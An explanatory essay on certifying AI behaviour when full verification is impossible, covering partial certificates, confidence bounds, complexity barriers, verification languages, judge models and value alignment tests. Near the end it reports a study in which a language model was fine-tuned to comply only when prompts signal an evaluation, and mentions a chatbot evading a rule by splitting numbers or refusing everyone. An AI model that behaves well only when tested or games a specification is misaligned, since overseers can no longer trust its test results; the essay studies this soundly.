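# Certifying the behaviour of AI systems when full verification is impossible: restricted input domains and partial certificates

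## What a certificate says and what it leaves open

Certifying an AI system means producing a statement about its behaviour that someone else can check. The idea comes from software engineering, where people have for decades written mathematical proofs that particular programs do what they should. Modern AI systems are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers (weights) learned from examples. The best known are language models, which take in a text (the prompt) and write a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. No practical method can prove that a large language model behaves as intended on every prompt. Researchers can establish narrower claims, such as that a small network obeys a rule on one region of its inputs, or that a chatbot breaks a rule in less than a stated share of its answers.

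A sorting program shows what full verification looks like. Agarwal (2026) observes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that such a program earns trust through a proof about every list it could receive, and that no record of past successes can replace this proof. The proof can be short even though there are infinitely many lists. Insertion sort, for example, picks up items one at a time and puts each in its place among the items already in order. If the first *k* items are in order before a step, the first *k* + 1 are in order after it. A single item is trivially in order, so any list is in order when the program stops. Attempting such a proof can also reveal bugs. De Gouw and de Boer tried to prove the correctness of TimSort, the default sorting routine in Java, Android and Python, and failed because TimSort had a bug, though it was already running on billions of computers and phones.

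Nobody has an argument of this kind for a language model, for two reasons. First, nobody can write down what the proof should conclude. Unlike "in order", a correct translation from English to Hindi has no mathematical definition, and Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that people train networks for such tasks precisely because they cannot define them. Second, nobody knows of a statement about a model's billions of weights that would correspond to "the first *k* items are in order". Developers test their models instead, and Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes how often the model answered harmlessly when testers sent it harmful requests. Such tests cover very few of the possible inputs, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token prompts.

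### The terms

The *system* is the exact thing the claim is about, including its settings, so one model run at two temperatures counts as two systems for certification. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model's replies to one prompt and saw no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0.

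A *property* is a precise condition on inputs and outputs that is either true or false of the system. For example, "the chatbot never prints a sixteen-digit number" is a property, but "the chatbot is helpful" is too imprecise to be one. Albarghouthi writes properties in two parts, a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output, and gives the example of a program that adds 1 to *x*, with the property that whenever *x* is at most 0.1, the result is at most 1. An input of 0.1 gives 1.1, so the property is false, and 0.1 is a *counterexample*. One counterexample disproves a property of this "whenever" form, but successful trials prove it only if they cover all the inputs.

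The *domain* is the set of inputs that the claim covers, or a probability distribution over inputs. For example, it could be the set of all pictures that differ from a given picture by at most a tenth of full brightness in each pixel, or the distribution of questions that customers send to a help desk. A *certificate* is a checkable statement that a named system has a named property on a named domain, with its assumptions listed. For example, a certificate could state that a particular network labels every picture in the set above as a 7, provided it runs in exact arithmetic.

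A *verifier* is a procedure that either issues a certificate or does not. It is *sound* if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and *complete* if it certifies every system that has it. A verifier can be trivially sound by rejecting every system, or trivially complete by approving every system. A verifier is *tractable* if its running time grows only moderately with the size of the system (technically, at most polynomially). Trying every input is sound and complete on a finite domain, but there can be far too many inputs to try. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, just large enough for one handwritten digit, has 2^784 possible versions, or about 10^236. Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once over an open-ended domain.

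Agarwal trained a toy network with two inputs to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, then ran a fast, sound but incomplete verifier on larger and larger boxes inside that region. The verifier certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region and returned no verdict on the largest ones. The network may break the rule somewhere in those boxes, or the verifier's arithmetic may be too coarse to show that it does not, so the missing verdict is not evidence of a fault.

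That verifier was *white-box*, meaning it worked from the network's weights. A *black-box* method sees only outputs on chosen inputs, as when a tester sends a chatbot a thousand questions and counts the bad answers. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a programming language for writing and certifying properties of language models, argues that black-box sampling gives the strongest guarantees attainable for real deployments, because white-box methods do not scale to large models and companies keep their weights private. This is a little too strong, because Lumos can also call on the verifier from *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which computes guaranteed limits for one prompt at a time. That verifier does not analyse the weights, but it needs the probability that the model assigns to every possible next token, which ordinary chatbot users do not see.

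### Three ways to be partial

A certificate for an AI system can be weaker than the sorting proof because it covers only some inputs, allows some failures, or applies to only part of the system.

The most familiar partial certificates cover a limited range of inputs. Albarghouthi describes a much-studied network that steers an aircraft away from intruders by scoring each possible manoeuvre and choosing the one with the lowest score. One property applies only when the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's is at most 60. Under those conditions, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500, to keep the network from rating inaction too poorly when the intruder is slow and distant. A proof of the property covers all of the infinitely many situations that meet the conditions, but not an intruder 10,000 feet away,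 where a pilot would most want assurance. Researchers have proved other properties of the same network, but Albarghouthi acknowledges that together they still do not cover every scenario.

Other certificates cover a broad domain and tolerate some failures in it. Chaudhary and colleagues give as a typical specification that the model's reply is safe with probability at least 0.99 over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm. Such a certificate can be true even if a particular prompt makes the model fail every time, as long as prompts like it make up less than 1% of the distribution. This may be good enough for a user who comes across prompts at random, but an attacker will search for the ones that fail. The same method can also certify that a model is usually unsafe. For the vision-language model Qwen-VL, acting as a driving assistant, Chaudhary and colleagues found with high confidence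 that at most 10% of its replies were safe in scenarios with a right turn in the rain.

The remaining kind of certificate covers only one component or one output of a system. Many developers use a second model as a *judge*, which reads the first model's replies and decides whether they break a rule. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives a certified upper limit on the judge's error rate over a given distribution of prompts and one fixed model's replies to them. A low error rate for the judge does not mean that the replies are safe. If the developer replaces the model that writes the replies and their distribution changes, the judge needs a new certificate even though it has not changed. Sorting again gives an example of a certificate for a single output. Anyone who receives a sorted list can check that it is in order and holds the same items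 as the original, and can then rely on that list without trusting the program, but the check gives no reason to trust the next list.

These limits often occur together. The judge's certificate covers one component, and it also allows some errors.

### Proof, confidence bound, estimate

How much a certificate covers is separate from how firmly it holds. Suppose someone wants to know how likely a model is to give a harmful reply to one fixed prompt.

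The simplest approach is to sample replies and report the share that are harmful, such as 0.3% for three in a thousand. This *estimate* may be very close to the truth, but it comes with no limit on how far off it could be. Nazeri and colleagues class most earlier work on rare harmful replies as estimation, including some quite sophisticated methods. An estimate can still be the most useful number available, for instance when the only guaranteed statement is that the rate lies between 0 and 30%.

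A *confidence bound* uses a formula to turn the count from the same thousand replies into a limit on the true rate. The formula requires the replies to be independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about. A 95% confidence level means that the procedure, if repeated on fresh samples, would give a false limit at most 5% of the time. A claim such as "a failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence" therefore needs both percentages, and it is a mistake to merge them, because the 1% is a limit on the model's failure rate while the 95% describes how reliably the procedure gives true limits.

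A *proof* does not depend on luck in sampling. It is possible here because a language model assigns an explicit probability to each next token, and multiplying these along a reply gives the exact probability of that reply. BEAVER explores possible replies, starting with the most likely, and adds up the probabilities of those that satisfy a property and those that violate it. Say it has found complete replies with a total probability of 0.70 that satisfy the property and others with a total of 0.02 that violate it, which leaves 0.28 unexplored. The probability of a satisfactory reply is then at least 0.70, even if every unexplored reply violates the property, and at most 0.98, even if they all satisfy it. Nazeri and colleagues compute only a lower bound on the probability of harm, which would be 0.02 in this example. As Wadhwa and colleagues note, such a bound alone can show that a model is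 unsafe but never that it is safe.

Researchers can combine the two kinds of guarantee. Wadhwa and colleagues randomly sampled prompts from a distribution of adversarial prompts and used BEAVER to count how many were provably risky, meaning that the probability of a satisfactory reply fell below a set threshold. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the distribution was risky, on every task and all five models they tried. Each prompt counted as risky was proven to be so, but the 42% figure is a confidence bound because the prompts were a sample.

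A proof that a program is correct can fail in practice if one of its assumptions is false. Binary search finds an item in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the range where the item could be. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained a version that Bentley had proved correct and then tested, but Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that it still had a bug. The program found the midpoint by adding two positions and dividing by two. On a very long list, the sum exceeds the largest whole number that the computer's format can hold, so the program computes the wrong midpoint. The proof had assumed that whole numbers have no upper limit. With AI systems, the weak assumption is more often the definition of failure. BEAVER's limits are exact relative to the program that labels each reply as satisfactory or not, so if that program mistakes a threat for a joke, the limits will be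 based on the wrong label.

### Five questions

Agarwal asks anyone who makes a safety claim to specify what the guarantee covers and what it doesn't. Batalis (2026), drawing on laboratory biochemistry in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, similarly asks evaluators to establish what an evaluation measured before deciding which claims it supports. For a certificate, these requests lead to five questions.

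1. Which system?
2. Which property?
3. Which inputs?
4. How strong is the guarantee?
5. Under which assumptions?

Suppose a retailer announces: "We certify that our customer-service chatbot is safe. In 10,000 tests it never promised a refund that our policy forbids."

The system has to include the model's version, the standing instructions that the retailer puts before each conversation, the temperature and any filter on the replies. If the supplier updates the model, the tests no longer cover the system in use. The property is much narrower than "safe", since a chatbot that leaks home addresses could pass every test. It is also vague, because wording such as "you should be able to get your money back" may or may not count as a promise. A person or a judge model had to decide whether the chatbot had made a promise in each of the 10,000 tests.

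As for the inputs, it matters a great deal whether the test questions were a random draw from real customers' messages or a list that the staff made up. It matters too whether the tests stopped after one reply, because a customer who argues for twenty turns is then outside the domain. "Never" describes the tests and nothing beyond them. If staff made up the questions, the clean record is an estimate at best. If the questions were a random draw, it supports a confidence bound, and the retailer could defend a statement such as this one:

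> Version 4.1 of the chatbot, with the instructions and settings of 1 November, promises a forbidden refund in fewer than 1 in 1,000 first replies to messages like those that customers sent in October. This holds with 95% confidence and relies on our judge model to recognise such promises.

At 200,000 first replies a month, that limit still allows nearly 200 forbidden promises. If the judge misses half of them, the limit weakens to 1 in 500, which allows nearly 400. The certificate also depends on new messages being "like those that customers sent in October", and a Christmas sale with new refund rules would be enough to make them differ.

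## Why no verifier can settle every case, and what the proofs do not rule out

Agarwal describes a trilemma in which a verifier can have any two of soundness, completeness and tractability, but never all three. Exhaustive search is sound and complete but slow, a fast and cautious verifier is sound but incomplete, and approving everything is fast and complete but unsound. The disputed claim is that no verifier could ever have all three properties.

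Agarwal's impossibility argument has four premises. The property must depend only on what the system computes, not on how it is written. Some systems must have the property and others lack it. The certificate must cover an open-ended domain. The verifier must reach the right verdict on every system in a large class, not just the one someone wants to deploy. Agarwal derives the impossibility from these premises in two ways. The *semantic barrier* comes from the difficulty of the computation, and the *statistical barrier* comes from the limits of finite evidence. Agarwal describes the barriers as independent. If they are, a flaw in one would not invalidate the other.

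The first version of the paper, from March 2026, used "generality" where the May revision uses "completeness". Generality required the verifier to certify every aligned system and the certificate to cover every input. The revision still treats restricting the inputs to a smaller domain as a loss of completeness. It is better to keep the two requirements separate, because a verifier can be complete for a small domain.

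The March version also had a third barrier, which held that two networks can give identical outputs on every input and still differ in alignment. This contradicted the premise that alignment depends only on what a system computes. The evidence did not support the claim either. It included game-playing agents trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far end, which learned to run to the end instead of to the coin. Such an agent behaves like a coin-seeking one in training but not when the coin is moved, so the two compute different functions. The revision relies on the other two barriers.

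### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. The proof builds on the fact that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops (the halting problem).

Suppose a developer had a perfect checker for the property "never prints a sixteen-digit number". To find out whether some program Q stops, the developer could write a new program that runs Q with its output switched off and then prints a sixteen-digit number. The new program violates the property exactly when Q stops. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

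Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Insertion sort, for example, can be proved correct in a few lines.

It also applies only to *Turing-complete* classes of systems, which can carry out any computation that any program can. Agarwal cites several proofs that transformers, the networks behind language models, are Turing-complete, but these proofs are for idealised transformers with unlimited numerical precision or unlimited text to work in. Agarwal concedes that a model of fixed size is not Turing-complete. Such a model has a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, someone could in principle run each prompt once and settle any checkable property of the replies. This would take too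 long for anyone to finish, but the problem is still decidable. A model that can store notes in external files comes closer to the idealised case, though real disks are also finite.

### The hardness of checking a network of fixed size

For real networks, the semantic barrier depends on a result about running time. Agarwal takes it from Katz and colleagues, who proved in 2017 that verifying networks made of ReLU units is NP-complete. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in polynomial time, and P is the class that a program can solve quickly. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

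The difficulty comes from the number of possible patterns of units that output zero. Once a pattern is fixed, the rest of the network is linear, and standard methods can quickly determine whether a linear property, such as "the score stays below 1,500", ever fails there. But *k* units allow up to 2^*k* patterns, which is about 10^90 for 300 units. Checking a proposed counterexample takes only one run of the network, so the search for counterexamples belongs to NP.

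Turning logical formulas into networks shows that this search is as hard as anything in NP. For example, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "*a* or *b* or not *c*" becomes the expression 1 − ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*). This equals 0 if *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true, which is the only way to break the condition, and equals 1 otherwise. A network can compute one such expression for each condition and add up the results. The total reaches the number of conditions if and only if some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The full construction needs more units to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A fast verifier for the property "the total always stays below the number of conditions" would therefore quickly solve the *satisfiability* problem, which is NP-complete.

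A counterexample is always a short disproof of a false property, but most researchers expect that some true properties have no short proof. For any such property, even a verifier with unlimited time could not produce a certificate that others could check quickly.

Still, NP-completeness concerns the worst cases in an infinite family of networks, and it does not determine how hard a given network is to verify. Nobody deliberately builds trained networks to encode logic puzzles, but nothing guarantees that they are easy to verify. Agarwal accepts that sound and complete solvers are practical for moderately sized components such as embedded controllers. However, success with small networks is weak evidence about networks with billions of weights.

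### P versus NP in December 2026

NP-completeness rules out a fast method only if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow confirmed on 3 December that the problem was still open, and expected no proof soon from people or machines. Two results from that autumn were close enough to the question to need explaining.

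In October, OpenAI proved that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve satisfiability problems with three variables per condition, like the one above, grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some positive constant. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's time as roughly 2^(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)), which is less than exponential but far more than polynomial. So we can no longer safely argue that complete verification must take exponential time because every NP-complete problem does.

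The algorithm has no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. The theoretical gain may not carry over to neural networks either. Fortnow points out that it does not carry over to the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into satisfiability adds too many variables. Encoding a neural network's arithmetic as a formula would probably add too many as well.

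In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof gives no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson reported 96% confidence that P ≠ NP. He had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% because of the exponential-time result, then raised it by a point because of VP ≠ VNP.

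So the semantic barrier very probably holds in the worst case. An answer to P versus NP might not matter much to people who verify networks. Fortnow notes that even if P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use, and that if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the problems people care about.

### A verifier that sees only outputs

The statistical barrier does not depend on P versus NP. Agarwal illustrates it with a classifier whose behaviour is acceptable on one side of a single threshold τ and unacceptable on the other. A verifier may query the classifier at *n* points and must then decide which inputs to certify.

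Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1 and the verifier queries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. If the threshold is at 0.35, the answers change between 0.3 and 0.4, but the verifier cannot tell where in that gap. A sound verifier therefore cannot certify anything inside the gap, and it misses acceptable inputs with a total length of 0.05, or 5% of the domain. In general, *n* queries leave *n* + 1 gaps, at least one of which has a length of 1/(*n* + 1) or more. An adversary who puts the threshold in the middle of that gap makes the verifier miss at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) of the domain. The verifier needs 49 queries to get this figure down to 1%, and no finite number of queries brings it to zero.

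Agarwal states this limit for any sound, deterministic verifier that makes *n* queries, but the argument works only if the verifier fixes all its queries before the adversary places the threshold. A verifier that chooses each query based on the last answer can use binary search. It queries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on, and after nine queries the threshold lies in a gap of length 1/512. The missed share is then at most 0.2%, compared with 5% for the nine evenly spaced queries.

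A white-box verifier does even better, because it can read the threshold τ of such a classifier from its weights and certify exactly the acceptable side without making any queries. The boundary of a real network is much harder to extract, but that difficulty is computational and falls under the semantic barrier. An infinite domain is not an obstacle either, because a ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so a finite calculation can cover infinitely many inputs.

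Testers who can see only outputs face a harder problem than the threshold example suggests. Halving works there because the example has one boundary, with everything acceptable on one side. It does not help with a chatbot that misbehaves only after one particular password, because a tester who has not tried that password has no sign that it exists. Published safety results often have the same limitation. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, but Agarwal observes that this figure came from an internal set of test prompts and gives no bound on misbehaviour for other prompts.

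The claim that the barriers are independent is wrong. If P = NP, a program could decide in polynomial time whether any ReLU network has a counterexample to a linear property, which would make it a sound, complete and tractable verifier. The statistical barrier would not prevent this, because the program reads the weights. The same is true for a language model at temperature zero, if prompts and replies have a maximum length and a fast program can label the replies. The trilemma therefore depends entirely on P ≠ NP for verifiers with access to the weights, while the statistical barrier holds for verifiers without access whether or not P = NP. Agarwal's two results are sound, but they apply to different kinds of verifier and do not support each other.

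### One machine or every machine

If undecidability applies only to idealised machines, requiring AI systems to be finite could avoid it. Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 to restrict advanced AI to finite machines that always stop. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies with a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

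The theorem concerns finite structures, meaning finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as employees and who manages whom. Some logical sentences are true in every finite structure, and Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list them all. The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run by giving the starting state, requiring each step to follow from the one before, and requiring a step at which the program stops. Some finite structure fits this description exactly if the program stops, since a run that stops has finitely many steps and uses a finite amount of memory. The program therefore runs forever exactly if the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure, so an algorithm that could decide which sentences are true in every finite structure could also decide whether the program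 stops. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether safety properties hold across all possible finite hardware configurations.

The theorem does not apply to a single machine of known size. As Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges, exhaustive search can settle any property of one fixed structure. A hospital that runs one model on one server does not need a guarantee about every possible server. Gumbau Mezquita responds that a system that rewrites itself could turn into any configuration next, but this argument does not apply to a fixed model. The theorem also does not rule out proofs that cover every size. For example, a person can prove that insertion sort works on lists of every finite length because the program has a simple structure.

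Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking even a single finite structure is intractable in the worst case, because the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. The worst case here covers every specification that can be written in a very expressive logic, whereas a developer has only a handful to check. The paper also overstates what follows from P ≠ PSPACE when it says that some specifications would then allow no method faster than exponential. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods, and many growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential, as the October algorithm for satisfiability illustrates.

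Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has a finite number of positions, but at about 10^44 there are far too many to search. A partial certificate for chess could still cover the endgame of king and rook against a lone king, where beginners learn a method that forces checkmate from thousands of positions without searching through each one.

The paper exempts "narrow" AI, which it defines as systems that can be described in a decidable logic, such as the arithmetic of real numbers. By that definition, a ReLU network with fixed weights is narrow, however capable it is, because it only adds, multiplies and compares real numbers. The static argument is therefore weakest for the kind of system people most often try to verify.

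### Building systems that can be verified

All these theorems are about verifiers that must work on any system. Developers can choose to build a system that a verifier can handle.

Ordinary programming already works this way. Many languages have a type checker, which rejects programs that might, for example, multiply a number by a name. By Rice's theorem, no type checker can accept exactly the programs that never make this mistake. Language designers therefore let the checker reject some harmless programs, which programmers rewrite until they pass. This takes extra work, but it does not let a faulty program through. With *proof-carrying code*, the developer supplies a proof along with the program, and the recipient only has to check it. The developer, who knows why the program should work, does the harder job of finding the proof.

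Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among several containment strategies, each of which gives up some generality, speed or exactness. This is true, but how much is lost depends on the system. An aircraft controller has a narrow task, so its makers lose little by keeping it small enough to verify. A general-purpose chatbot could lose most of what makes it useful. Programmers can restructure a program because they wrote it, but training sets a model's weights to improve performance, and nobody has shown how to build a system that has both the abilities of a leading language model and a proof. Designing systems to be verifiable therefore refutes the claim that certified AI is impossible in principle, but it does not help someone who has to certify a large model that already exists.

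### How much a verifier could cover

For existing models, the useful question is how close a verifier can get to full coverage. Agarwal splits this into four open questions. For language models of the current size, how little of a bounded domain can a sound and tractable verifier miss? How much of the domain can a sound and complete verifier cover before the computation becomes impractical? How much would interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, extend that coverage? And how will the answers change as models grow and tools improve? Agarwal's only measurements come from the toy network with two inputs, where a fast verifier covered about half the region, and there is no reason to expect that figure to carry over to a language model.

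Answering these questions also requires a way to measure a share of the inputs. Area is a natural measure when the inputs are points in a square, but prompts have no natural measure. If every string of tokens counts equally, nearly all of the domain is gibberish, and a certificate could cover 99% of it without including any sentence a person would type. A certificate for every message that customers have ever sent to a help desk would cover almost 0%. A coverage figure for a language model is meaningful only if it weights prompts by how likely they are to occur, or by how much harm a bad reply to them could do.

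## Writing alignment down as a property that can be checked

No verifier can test whether a system "behaves as intended" until someone states which behaviour counts as wrong. For a network that outputs a few numbers, that statement can be a set of inequalities. For a chatbot, it is usually the verdict of a judge. For an agent that plans ahead, it can be agreement with a person's *reward function*, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. Each leaves out part of what people mean by alignment.

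### Inequalities

Most verifiers for small networks read properties in a language called VNN-LIB, which labels a network's inputs X0, X1 and so on, and its outputs Y0, Y1 and so on. Take again the aircraft network, whose score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 when a slow intruder is far away. A few lines would limit the distance and the speeds, and one more would deal with the score:

`(assert (>= Y0 1500.0))`

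The sign is the reverse of the one in the rule because the file describes a counterexample. Under the rules of the yearly contest between verifiers, set out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool proves the property by showing that no input satisfies the whole description. If the file's author wrote "<" by mistake, the file would describe cases where the network obeys the rule, and the tool would soon find one and report it as a violation.

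The numbers also have to be in the network's own units, which for many networks are rescaled values rather than feet and seconds. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) criticises earlier specification languages for making users work directly with these inputs. If a user makes a mistake in the conversion, any resulting proof will be valid but for the wrong property.

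Some simple rules compare two runs of a network. For example, a lender may want a guarantee that an applicant's score never falls when only their income rises. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed only one network and one run, so users merged two copies of the network into a single file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) objects that the file users verified was therefore not the one they deployed. Version 2.0 allows several networks and runs. It also lets users specify the type of number the network uses, because verifiers often assume exact arithmetic while computers round.

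Rounding caused trouble in the competition too. The organisers used to accept counterexamples that missed the limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the exact property while another found a counterexample to the loosened one. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet its limits exactly.

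A more serious limitation is that inequalities can describe only quantities that the network receives or produces as numbers. "Brake if there is a pedestrian" cannot be written as an inequality on pixels, because nobody can say which pixel values make up a pedestrian.

### A judge in place of a definition

When nobody can define a violation, a developer can have a judge model label the outputs. "The judge approves the reply" is then a precise property that a program can check. It is easy to confuse with the property the developer cares about, "the reply is harmless", which follows from the judge's approval only when the judge is right.

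Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested six judge models on replies to about 350 prompts. Some prompts concerned violence and other overt harms, while the rest asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. The researchers translated the replies into five languages and also paraphrased the advice. The judges were fairly consistent about violence and much less so about advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it at all. The other judges mostly accepted the advice, so they were in effect applying a different specification from Haiku's.

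Raw agreement figures understate this inconsistency. On the safety of advice, one judge, Command-A, gave matching labels across languages 98.7% of the time. But it gave nearly every reply the same label, so it would have matched itself almost as often by chance. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, it scored 0.09. All six judges are old or small models by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

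The direction of a judge's errors also matters, because missed violations make a measured failure rate too low and false alarms make it too high. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, and one made up to twenty times as many misses as false alarms. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks, the judge instead made 112 false alarms and only 2 misses on replies that drew on memory. It agreed with a human annotator on 95.5% of replies written without memory but only 86.8% of those written with it. Developers therefore need to measure a judge's errors on the kind of reply it will label. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines instead treat the labels as true or apply rough corrections.

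### A driver's test for values

In 2021, Brown and colleagues asked whether a person could check an AI agent's alignment without watching it in every situation, using as few questions as possible. They called this problem *value alignment verification*. They count an agent as exactly aligned in an environment if, from every starting state, no other behaviour would score higher on the person's reward function. A looser version lets the agent fall short of the best possible score by at most a chosen amount ε.

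Their exact test assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it always does what is best by its own reward function. It also assumes that rewards are linear in a list of *features*, such as minutes of travel, so that the reward can be calculated by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results.

Let **w** be the person's list of weights and **w′** the agent's. For an action *a* in state *s*, let Φ(*s*, *a*) be the total of each feature that the person would expect after taking *a* and then acting as well as possible by **w**. The person prefers *a* to *b* if **w** · (Φ(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*, *b*)) is positive. The agent's weights have to agree:

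**w′** · (Φ(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*, *b*)) > 0

The weights that satisfy one such inequality form a *half-space*, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through zero. The aligned weights must satisfy the inequality for every state and every inferior action, so they form the intersection of these half-spaces. If the person has a single best action in each state, the intersection contains exactly the weights that make the person's policy the only optimal one.

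Suppose a delivery robot's routes have two features, minutes of travel and flowerbeds crossed. The person's weights are −1 and −4, so crossing a flowerbed is as bad as four minutes' delay. The robot's weights are −*a* and −*b*. It works in four gardens, and in each it can either cross one flowerbed or go round.

| Extra time to go round | What the person prefers | Condition on the robot |
|---|---|---|
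| 2 minutes | Go round | *b* > 2*a* |
| 3 minutes | Go round | *b* > 3*a* |
| 6 minutes | Cross | *b* < 6*a* |
| 9 minutes | Cross | *b* < 9*a* |

In the 3-minute garden, for example, going round adds three minutes and saves one flowerbed, so the difference in features is (3, −1). Multiplying by the robot's weights gives −3*a* + *b*, which must be positive. Together, *b* > 3*a* and *b* < 6*a* imply that *a* is positive, and the other two conditions follow. The aligned weights form a wedge between the lines *b* = 3*a* and *b* = 6*a*. The tester needs to ask only what the robot would do in the 3-minute and 6-minute gardens. If more gardens were added with detours shorter than three minutes or longer than six, the tester would need no further questions.

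With more features, a computer can find the redundant questions by linear programming. For each question's half-space, it looks for weights that lie outside that half-space but inside all the others. If there are none, the tester can drop the question.

A robot with *a* = 1 and *b* = 5 correctly passes the test because it makes the person's choice in all four gardens. But in a garden with a detour of four and a half minutes, it would go round where the person would cross. The test result covers only the environments from which the tester derived the conditions. Brown and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments. This is possible because any positive multiple of the person's weights leads to the same best choices wherever the same features determine the reward.

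The exact test requires an agent that truthfully reveals its weights, its rewards or its preferences between courses of action. In a gridworld (a simulated world of squares) representing an island, two preference questions were enough. One established that the agent preferred reaching the goal to staying longer on land, and the other that it preferred being on land to being in the water. For cases where testers can observe only actions, Brown and colleagues offer heuristics, which may pass a misaligned agent. In a simulated driving task, they dropped the assumption that the person can write down the reward function. The tester had to infer the person's values from choices between pairs of trajectories, and the verification was only approximate.

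Later research has mostly adapted the idea to robots. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) argues that comparing reward functions is enough when a person and a robot choose from the same actions, and that a driver's test matters more when they do separate tasks. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Trinh, Chen and Brown have the robot infer from a person's demonstrations which reward functions the person might have, compute a high-confidence bound on its own performance, and use that bound to decide whether it needs more demonstrations.

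A language model does not obviously have one reward function that it follows everywhere. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) shows that if an agent can detect signs of testing, a finite test cannot distinguish an agent that always complies from one that complies only during tests. To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation. It complied less reliably when the prompt only implied one. The delivery robot could likewise weigh flowerbeds correctly in an exam and ignore them at work. The rationality assumption rules this out, but no exam answer can confirm that assumption. The argument depends on the agent detecting the test, so it does not apply if testers can draw their questions from ordinary work without leaving any sign.

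### Satisfying the property in an unwanted way

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the property "the output is in order". Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input rules this out and completes the specification of sorting. Nobody can be sure that a specification for a chatbot is complete. A chatbot that must never print a sixteen-digit number can print two eight-digit halves. It can also satisfy every rule about what not to say by refusing to answer anyone.

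*Intent Formalization* (2026) uses the term *intent gap* for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. It proposes using AI to translate informal requests into formal specifications that developers can test or verify programs against. This could help a great deal with code, since a person can review a two-line specification more easily than a thousand-line program, but the reviewer still has to notice what the specification omits.

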